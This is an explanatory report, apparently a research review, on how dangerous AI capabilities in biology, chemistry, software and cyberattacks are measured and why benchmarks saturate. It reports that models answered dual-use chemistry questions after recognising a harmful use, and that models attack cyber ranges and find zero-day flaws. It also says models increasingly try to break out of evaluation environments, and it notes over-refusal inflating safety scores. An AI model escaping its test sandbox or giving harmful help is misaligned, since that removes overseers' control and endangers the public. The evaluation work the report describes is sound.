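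Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image. The answer depends on practical know-how that is hard to find online. The model has to pick out every correct statement from a list. A random guesser succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten, compared with once in four on an ordinary four-option question.

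Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on the test's questions in their own specialities. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of them, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Ho and Berg consider the test the most informative of the three benchmarks, but they are wary of inferring from any such test that a model would help an amateur make a weapon.

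By June 2025, models were close to the highest possible scores on WMDP and much of LAB-Bench, as happens with many benchmarks, but they still had some room to improve on the virology test. In 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model that beat the previous best scores on question-and-answer tests in biology.

Models have more room to improve in chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions that Scale AI, a data company, developed with input from the US government. All concern chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. More than 30 models averaged about 50 per cent, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models often answered questions even after identifying a possible harmful use.

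Multiple-choice formats make high scores easier to get, but they don't fully explain them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private sets, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024 and by 2025 were scoring up to 60 per cent higher than they did. If these models can't help someone build a working weapon, the reason probably isn't a lack of textbook knowledge.

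### Which questions still tell models apart

A percentage score gives an easy question as much weight as a hard one. Exam designers have long used item response theory (IRT) to get around this. IRT estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from nothing more than a table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the chance that model $m$ answers question $j$ correctly is

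$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, $a_j$, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability increases.

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable, so nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard or which models are strong. A question is rated hard if only models that do well on other questions get it right, and a model is rated able if it gets hard questions right. These estimates depend on each other, much as a chess player's rating depends on the strength of their opponents, and chess ratings settle with enough games.

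Take two models with abilities of 1 and 2, and two questions that both have a discrimination of 1.5. If the first question has a difficulty of $-3$, the models answer it correctly 99.8 and 99.9 per cent of the time, so it can hardly tell them apart. If the second has a difficulty of 1.5, they succeed 32 and 68 per cent of the time. Statisticians measure how much a question reveals about a model by its Fisher information:

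$$I_j = a_j^2\,P(1-P)$$

For the weaker model, the harder question carries nearly 90 times as much information as the easy one.

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, used item response theory (IRT) to identify what models have become able to do. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. The recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that theory links to real-world risk.

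An average over a whole benchmark can hide gains like these. Suppose every recent model solves the easiest 80 per cent of the tasks, and a new model solves half of the rest, up from a quarter for its predecessor. The overall score rises only from 85 to 90 per cent, although the new model has doubled its success on the tasks that matter most. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

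Item response theory (IRT) can't show that the hard tasks are the ones that matter for weapons. It estimates how hard each question is for models, and a question can be hard for them because it is obscure or badly worded. Ellison and colleagues therefore combine IRT with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks. The link between scores and danger then depends on the theory behind the taxonomy, and the models' answers can't confirm that theory.

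Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that the estimates also become unreliable when there are few models to compare. They split their models into two halves, fitted the equation to each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating questions in one half still discriminated in the other. On AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, those questions kept only 28 per cent of their apparent discrimination. The figure rose to 68 per cent when they added starting assumptions that rule out extreme values.

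### Eight safety benchmarks, three traits

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. These benchmarks test behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the results are not direct evidence about dangerous abilities. But they illustrate how little a benchmark's name can reveal about what it measures.

The researchers used IRT to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with a valid score on every question, to look for a few underlying traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One trait accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between models, two for 69 per cent and three for 77 per cent. They named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

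| Benchmark | What it tests | Trait it measured |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness |
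| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context | Contextual harm |

Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but they fall under three different traits. Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness, along with TruthfulQA, and that trait has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). A developer would therefore be wrong to report a high Do-Not-Answer score as evidence of strict refusals, and nobody could detect the mistake from the benchmark's name.

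HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated strongly (0.89), and both fell as scores on OR-Bench-Hard rose. A model can therefore look safer on HarmBench partly because it refuses more requests overall, including harmless ones.

The third trait is harder to interpret because AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight that use string matching, which checks the reply for set phrases. The others use a trained model as the judge. Some of what AdvBench and Health-ORSC have in common might come from the scoring method.

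### From answering questions to writing a protocol

A model that answers a question correctly may not be able to help a novice reach the same answer. Researchers test this with uplift trials, which compare how well people do with a model to how well they do with only the tools they already had, usually the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

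Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. That comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use models. The groups were also small, and participants knew which condition they were in.

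The models often did better alone than the novices who were using them. Sehwag's chemistry results show a similar pattern. Help from a model raised the scores of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from about 32 to about 48 per cent, but the best models reached 67 per cent by themselves. A benchmark score can therefore exceed what a user achieves with the model, even when the user is answering the same questions.

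The UK AI Security Institute went a step further and had non-experts write protocols for viral recovery, the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading model as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 34 per cent succeeded with a model. If half had succeeded, it would mean about 82 per cent.

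The institute grades protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It has also checked selected protocols in a laboratory. A high grade is therefore better evidence of danger than a correct multiple-choice answer. But as Musheno of CSIS points out, the 4.7 figure concerns writing a protocol, and somebody would still have to carry it out.

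### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off.

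Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The assessors did not know which participants had used models.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The confidence interval for the ratio between those rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

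The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. A panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of laboratory success by 4.7, as they did for written protocols, about 19 of the 77 people with models should have finished the core tasks, but only four did. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the comparison is rough, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

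There were signs that the models helped modestly. People with models did better than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial because the planned ones had so few successes to work with.

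Models that beat virologists on troubleshooting questions may have helped so little because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another possibility is that the participants didn't use the models well. For example, two-fifths of those with models never uploaded an image for one to examine. However, people who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

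The models also made mistakes that novices could not recognise. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that models of the period could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases but struggled to put them together in the right order. A benchmark that tests a whole step of the work may therefore predict laboratory results better than one that tests knowledge about it.

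Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so the trial's result may already be out of date. Their analysis can't show how much the better advice would help, because nobody went back to the laboratory to follow it. The UK AI Security Institute has reported, without giving detailed figures, that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This correlation could mean that the help worked, or that more determined people asked more questions.

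Even a laboratory trial is a proxy for the danger. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to make than influenza and cannot naturally replicate by itself, which made it safer to study. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps as separate tasks, while an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and connect the steps.

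In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a larger, fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that even uplift in the laboratory shouldn't be read directly as an increase in risk.

### Scores that are too low

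In the laboratory trial, benchmark scores made models look more helpful to novices than they were. Scores can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one long virology task, they scored each refusal as zero, so a model could get a low score because it refused to answer. Most benchmarks also allow only one answer per question, while an attacker can spend days asking follow-up questions and checking one model's answers against another's.

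Testers may also get a low score, or find nothing in a trial, because they considered the wrong kind of user. A trial in which undergraduates struggle to grow cells gives little evidence of what a model could do for an expert, who already has the practical skills and can recognise bad advice. Musheno describes work from 2026 in which researchers used AI models trained on genetic data to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 and obtained 16 that worked. Because the project required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, it does little to show what a novice could do.

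Some newer benchmarks are designed to resemble real laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Earlier benchmarks often used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which may leave out ambiguous images and failed experiments. A model that can read messy results correctly is probably more useful to a laboratory worker than one that can read published figures, but BioBasicsBench still tests the model without a person working alongside it.

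### Benchmarks as a screening test

Benchmarks are quick enough to repeat for every new model, unlike laboratory trials. Active Site's trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, and the models in it were more than six months old by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. In the same year, Scale AI could run its chemistry questions on more than 30 models.

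IRT can make benchmarks even cheaper to run. After each answer, a computer can update its estimate of the model's ability and choose the most informative remaining question. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions chosen this way were enough to recover the full score on several benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent. But because the short test only reproduces the full benchmark's score, it can't be a more valid measure than the full benchmark.

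Public benchmarks are also easier to interpret than many of the alternatives. Ho and Berg cite an uplift trial that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet-only baseline of 25 per cent, or 125 per cent. That might make sense if scores could go above 100, but Anthropic did not publish the range. With a public benchmark, outsiders can look at sample questions, judge what they test and compare models from different companies.

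Ho and Berg argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little biological risk, while a high one is ambiguous. On that view, a high score is like a positive result on a medical screening test, which is a reason for a more expensive examination but not a diagnosis. Developers could run benchmarks on every model and, as Ho and Berg suggest, hold laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. If scores rose suddenly on the difficult tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified, developers would have reason to hold the next trial sooner.

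A low score is reassuring, though, only if the testers elicited what the model knows and did not mistake refusals for ignorance. The questions must also cover help that the attacker needs. A model that fails a test of virology troubleshooting may be of little use to a novice, who would need that help, but still save an expert months of work on something else.

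## Why do hard tests stop being informative so quickly?

A test can support an upper bound on a model's ability only while the model still fails part of it. Once a model passes nearly everything, its results are consistent with the ability the hardest task requires or any higher level. Evaluators call a test saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models or provides an upper bound on their abilities.

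Models now often saturate hard tests within months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. METR's software tasks are a detailed example of how a measurement becomes unreliable near the top of its range.

### From human working time to a time horizon

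A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Choosing which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, one of the longer tasks, takes eight hours.

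METR timed skilled people as they attempted most of the tasks, for a total of 2,529 hours. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean. When METR has no usable human time for a task, its staff estimate one.

Each model then attempts each task several times, and software scores the attempts. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, $t$:

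$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a version of the item response equation from biology benchmarks, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. The slope $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon $h$ is the value of $t$ at which the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

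A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, like freelancers or recent hires. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained METR's own code to fix the same kinds of problem.

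### Why the top of the interval runs away

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, so that a model with a horizon of $h$ hours completes a task of $t$ hours with probability $h/(h+t)$. Give the model 31 tasks that each take a person eight hours, and let it try each one once. If the results are independent, models with different horizons have these chances of a perfect score:

| Time horizon | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing all 31 |
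|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 75.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 hours | 92.6% | 9.2% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.2% | 78.1% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.9% | 97.6% |

A perfect score rules out horizons below about 79 hours, because a model with a shorter horizon would achieve it less than 5 per cent of the time. It sets no upper limit, because longer horizons always fit the result better, which makes the best-fitting horizon infinite.

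A few failures are enough to set an upper limit again, but a loose one. If the model fails 12 of the 31 tasks, the best estimate is about 13 hours and the upper limit, under the same 5 per cent rule, is about 25. If it fails only three, the best estimate is 75 hours and the upper limit is about 290, nearly four times the estimate.

METR's real estimates have behaved in much the same way. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was about five hours, this change lowered the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

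That improvement lasted about three weeks. In February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

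METR calculates its intervals by drawing new sets of tasks at random from the existing ones, with repeats, and fitting the curve again to each set. Some of these sets leave out most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, which makes the fitted horizon very long. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour figure comes from extending the curve well beyond any task the model had tried.

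With so few hard tasks left, the estimate also depends heavily on the choice of curve. In a note on its methods, METR (2026) refitted Opus 4.6's results as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change improved the model's record. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and fitting those failures required a curve with a gentler slope, which moved its halfway point towards longer tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the estimate by up to 35 per cent.

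The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. About four-fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the best models. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

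These uncertainties matter less for the growth rate than for any one model's horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human times throughout the calculation, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster can use the growth rate alone, but a developer who wants to show that a model is below a capability threshold needs the horizon itself, which is less certain.

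Equal steps on the scale can also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who reads a long horizon as a direct measure of ability could easily misjudge how much a model has improved.

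### METR's harder tasks

In November 2026, METR published results on new tasks, many far longer than the old ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

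In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6, she raised this to more than 100 hours and suspected that her colleagues might struggle to write tasks that could measure it. Harder tasks later made long horizons measurable again. The November figure is much closer to her first prediction, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

The new tasks may not stay informative for long. If a suite can measure horizons up to eight times as long as today's best, horizons can double three times before they exceed its range. That would take about 11 months at 3.6 months per doubling, compared with 21 months at the older rate of seven months per doubling.

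Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when software can check them. Software checks also make those tasks easy to score in a benchmark, so benchmarks may be concentrated in the areas where models improve fastest.

In one of METR's judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

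These tasks are far from saturated, but they are hard to use as an upper bound. The scores depend on expert opinion, and a model that can't design a useful evaluation might still have good judgment about how to break into a bank. A score of zero also doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding, so the next model might score zero again or produce several useful designs.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

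Public tests of hacking ability lost much of their usefulness even earlier. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. By late 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Armadin sells AI red teaming, so it has a commercial reason to make this claim. Slater also thinks existing tests cover only the fundamentals. If so, a perfect score would be poor evidence that a model could attack a real company.

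Cyber ranges come closer to real attacks. In those built by the UK's AISI, experts arrange computers, services and weaknesses into a chain. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out the whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended company network.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point, no model had completed Cooling Tower, another AISI range, which simulates an industrial control system.

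AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later compromised even though it had no planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range's designers had thought through the likely threats. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's public authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

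GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

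By the same 5 per cent rule, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network. They don't show whether the model could break into harder networks, or how much harder those could be. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so Zero Energy went from too hard to too easy between that model and the next OpenAI models AISI tried. A test is most informative when a model passes about half the time, and AISI has no result in that range.

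The two Astra models still differed in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and \$168 of computing, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and \$429. The fastest reported solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50. Defenders can use these prices, because a criminal can repeat a \$168 attack on many companies. But the prices are for this network, and an attack on a better-defended one might cost far more or fail altogether.

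The result has several limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. A real company might have noticed the intruder and shut it out, though many companies have nobody watching at night. AISI also found that a setup mistake had given the models too much starting access, which made the range somewhat easier than intended.

These limitations weaken the case that Astra could break into any well-run company. Even so, Zero Energy does little to set an upper bound on the models' abilities, because AISI still has no task from it that the models failed. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

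### What a replacement costs

A longer task takes longer to calibrate. One METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, estimated the human time needed to add 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people completing every task:

$$50 \times 32 \times 2 = 3{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

That is 80 working weeks for one specialist, and more time than all the human attempts in METR's original study took. The researcher expected the work to cost well over a million dollars, not including pay for writing the tasks. The total could be much higher because people often fail the tasks. In the largest set of human attempts in METR's study, 286 of 558 succeeded.

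METR could save money by estimating the times, as it did for most of its long tasks, but it would then know less about what a horizon meant. It could also use fewer tasks, which would widen the interval. Spending more doesn't entirely solve the problem, because finding specialists, writing tasks and checking the scoring all take months. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so by the time a suite that takes seven months to build is finished, models will have horizons almost four times as long as those its designers had in mind.

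More realistic cyber tests also need especially good isolation. Slater told Axios that models increasingly try to break out of the environments where evaluators test them. If a model escapes from a range that closely resembles a company's systems, the simulated attack could become a real one.

Very long tasks may also measure something different from short ones. Cotra points out that a team can easily divide up a month-long software project, but ten people couldn't usefully share the work of fixing one simple bug. Many long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. If so, a model that could reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to finish projects of almost any size by splitting them among copies of itself, and a 1,000-hour task would be little harder than a 100-hour one. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since somebody still has to understand how the pieces fit together. If it did,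 an upper bound in hours on the tasks a model can complete would mean much less.

### Published questions and private ones

A benchmark can also lose value through contamination, which occurs when its questions end up in a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include published test questions and their solutions. A model can then produce an answer from memory that it could not have worked out.

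Contamination makes a model look more able than it is, so it doesn't directly produce false reassurance. But it gives developers an excuse to dismiss a high score, which is dangerous if the ability is real. It also makes a test uninformative sooner, because evaluators can't tell whether a later model has improved or has seen the answers.

METR keeps about 85 per cent of its tasks private and asks developers not to train on the rest. For most models, excluding the public tasks changes the estimated horizon by no more than 5 to 10 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, excluding them cut the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

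Contamination probably didn't cause the drop, although it looks as if it did. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR's analyst suspected that the drop mainly reflected how much a handful of tasks can affect an estimate. METR had access to the full results but still had to rely partly on Anthropic's word to judge whether contamination was the cause.

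Private tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, provided they stay private. METR has to send its tasks to the companies that run the models, so for open models it looks for providers that keep no data. Privacy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions and judging what they measure. And it doesn't stop a model from learning the skill itself. AISI had only just built Zero Energy, so the Astra models are unlikely to have memorised a solution.

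Evaluators can also replace old questions with new ones, but this makes results from different years harder to compare. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. To keep a consistent record, evaluators have to run old models on the new tasks, but METR did this for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

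Some evaluators use unsolved research problems, which can't have published answers. Models that attempt the same problem at the same time can be compared fairly. But once someone publishes a solution, the problem is no use for testing later models.

### Will any benchmark from 2026 still work in mid-2027?

The METR researcher who estimated the cost of new tasks also predicted that if AI progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models.

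For cyberattacks, this has arguably happened already. The two Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, before AISI had published a description of it. For software work, the prediction looks plausible. If the best horizon continues to double every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 100 by June 2027. A benchmark from 2026 would then need many tasks longer than that to give a useful upper bound, and each would take a specialist more than two working weeks.

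Some tests from 2026 still leave models plenty of room to improve. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from the group's work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In FrontierCyber, a cybersecurity benchmark from the testing company Irregular, models attack current, widely used systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that success rates remain low.

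A low score on such a test doesn't rule out danger, however. While working on FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in widely used programs and mobile devices. These tests might not saturate until 2028, but a model could fall well short of Epoch's standard and still be dangerous today, because an attacker may need only one such flaw, while an employer needs work that is good nearly every time.

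The prediction is less convincing for harms that depend on skills outside software. For example, some 2026 tests of practical laboratory help might still produce informative low scores in mid-2027. The prediction also applies only to the most advanced models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy remain evidence about that model and weaker ones, and AISI could use the same range to check a cheaper model or an open one that is some months behind.

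New benchmarks can delay the problem for the leading models only while those models lack the ability being tested. If a model can carry out a devastating cyberattack, no accurate test, even a new one, will rule that out.

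## How much can a model do that a test fails to bring out?

A model's score on a dangerous-capability test can rise severalfold without any change to its weights. In 2024, two researchers improved a model's performance on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, up to 20-fold by letting it use tools and reason step by step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites this result in setting out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from AI.

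A score reflects the model together with the prompt, tools, computing budget and any further training that testers gave it. If testers change one of these, they may find an ability that the earlier test missed.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. A tester can add a few solved examples or ask the model to work through a problem before answering, and neither takes any training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed these and other techniques applied to a model after its main training run.

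Tools can let a small model outperform a much larger one. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Testers can also write a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop, stores its notes and passes subtasks to copies of it. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS outperformed GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt, though it used about 80 times as much computing as a direct answer would have.

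Five points on a maths test and five points on a reading test are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted such gains into a common unit. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing $C$, and a new technique then raises its score. Let $C'$ be the computing they would have needed to train a model that reached the higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

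$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

In one study, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, trained to spot correct solutions, picked one to submit. Together they outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that didn't use this technique. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much computing to train, so the technique helped the smaller model more than a 26-fold increase in training computing would have.

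"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training run, so people who cannot afford to build a leading model can still improve one substantially.

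The individual figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and the published results they used often gave only a minimum for the gain. A figure can also be high because extra training barely helps on a particular benchmark. For one combination of techniques on a maths benchmark, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they call some of these estimates implausibly high. Many gains are also narrow, as a calculator won't help with virology, and the combined gain from two techniques is probably less than the product of their separate gains.

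### More time to work

Testers also limit how long a model can work, often by capping the total number of tokens it can read and write in one attempt. Until late 2025, raising this limit rarely changed the result of a cyber test, because many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a mistake.

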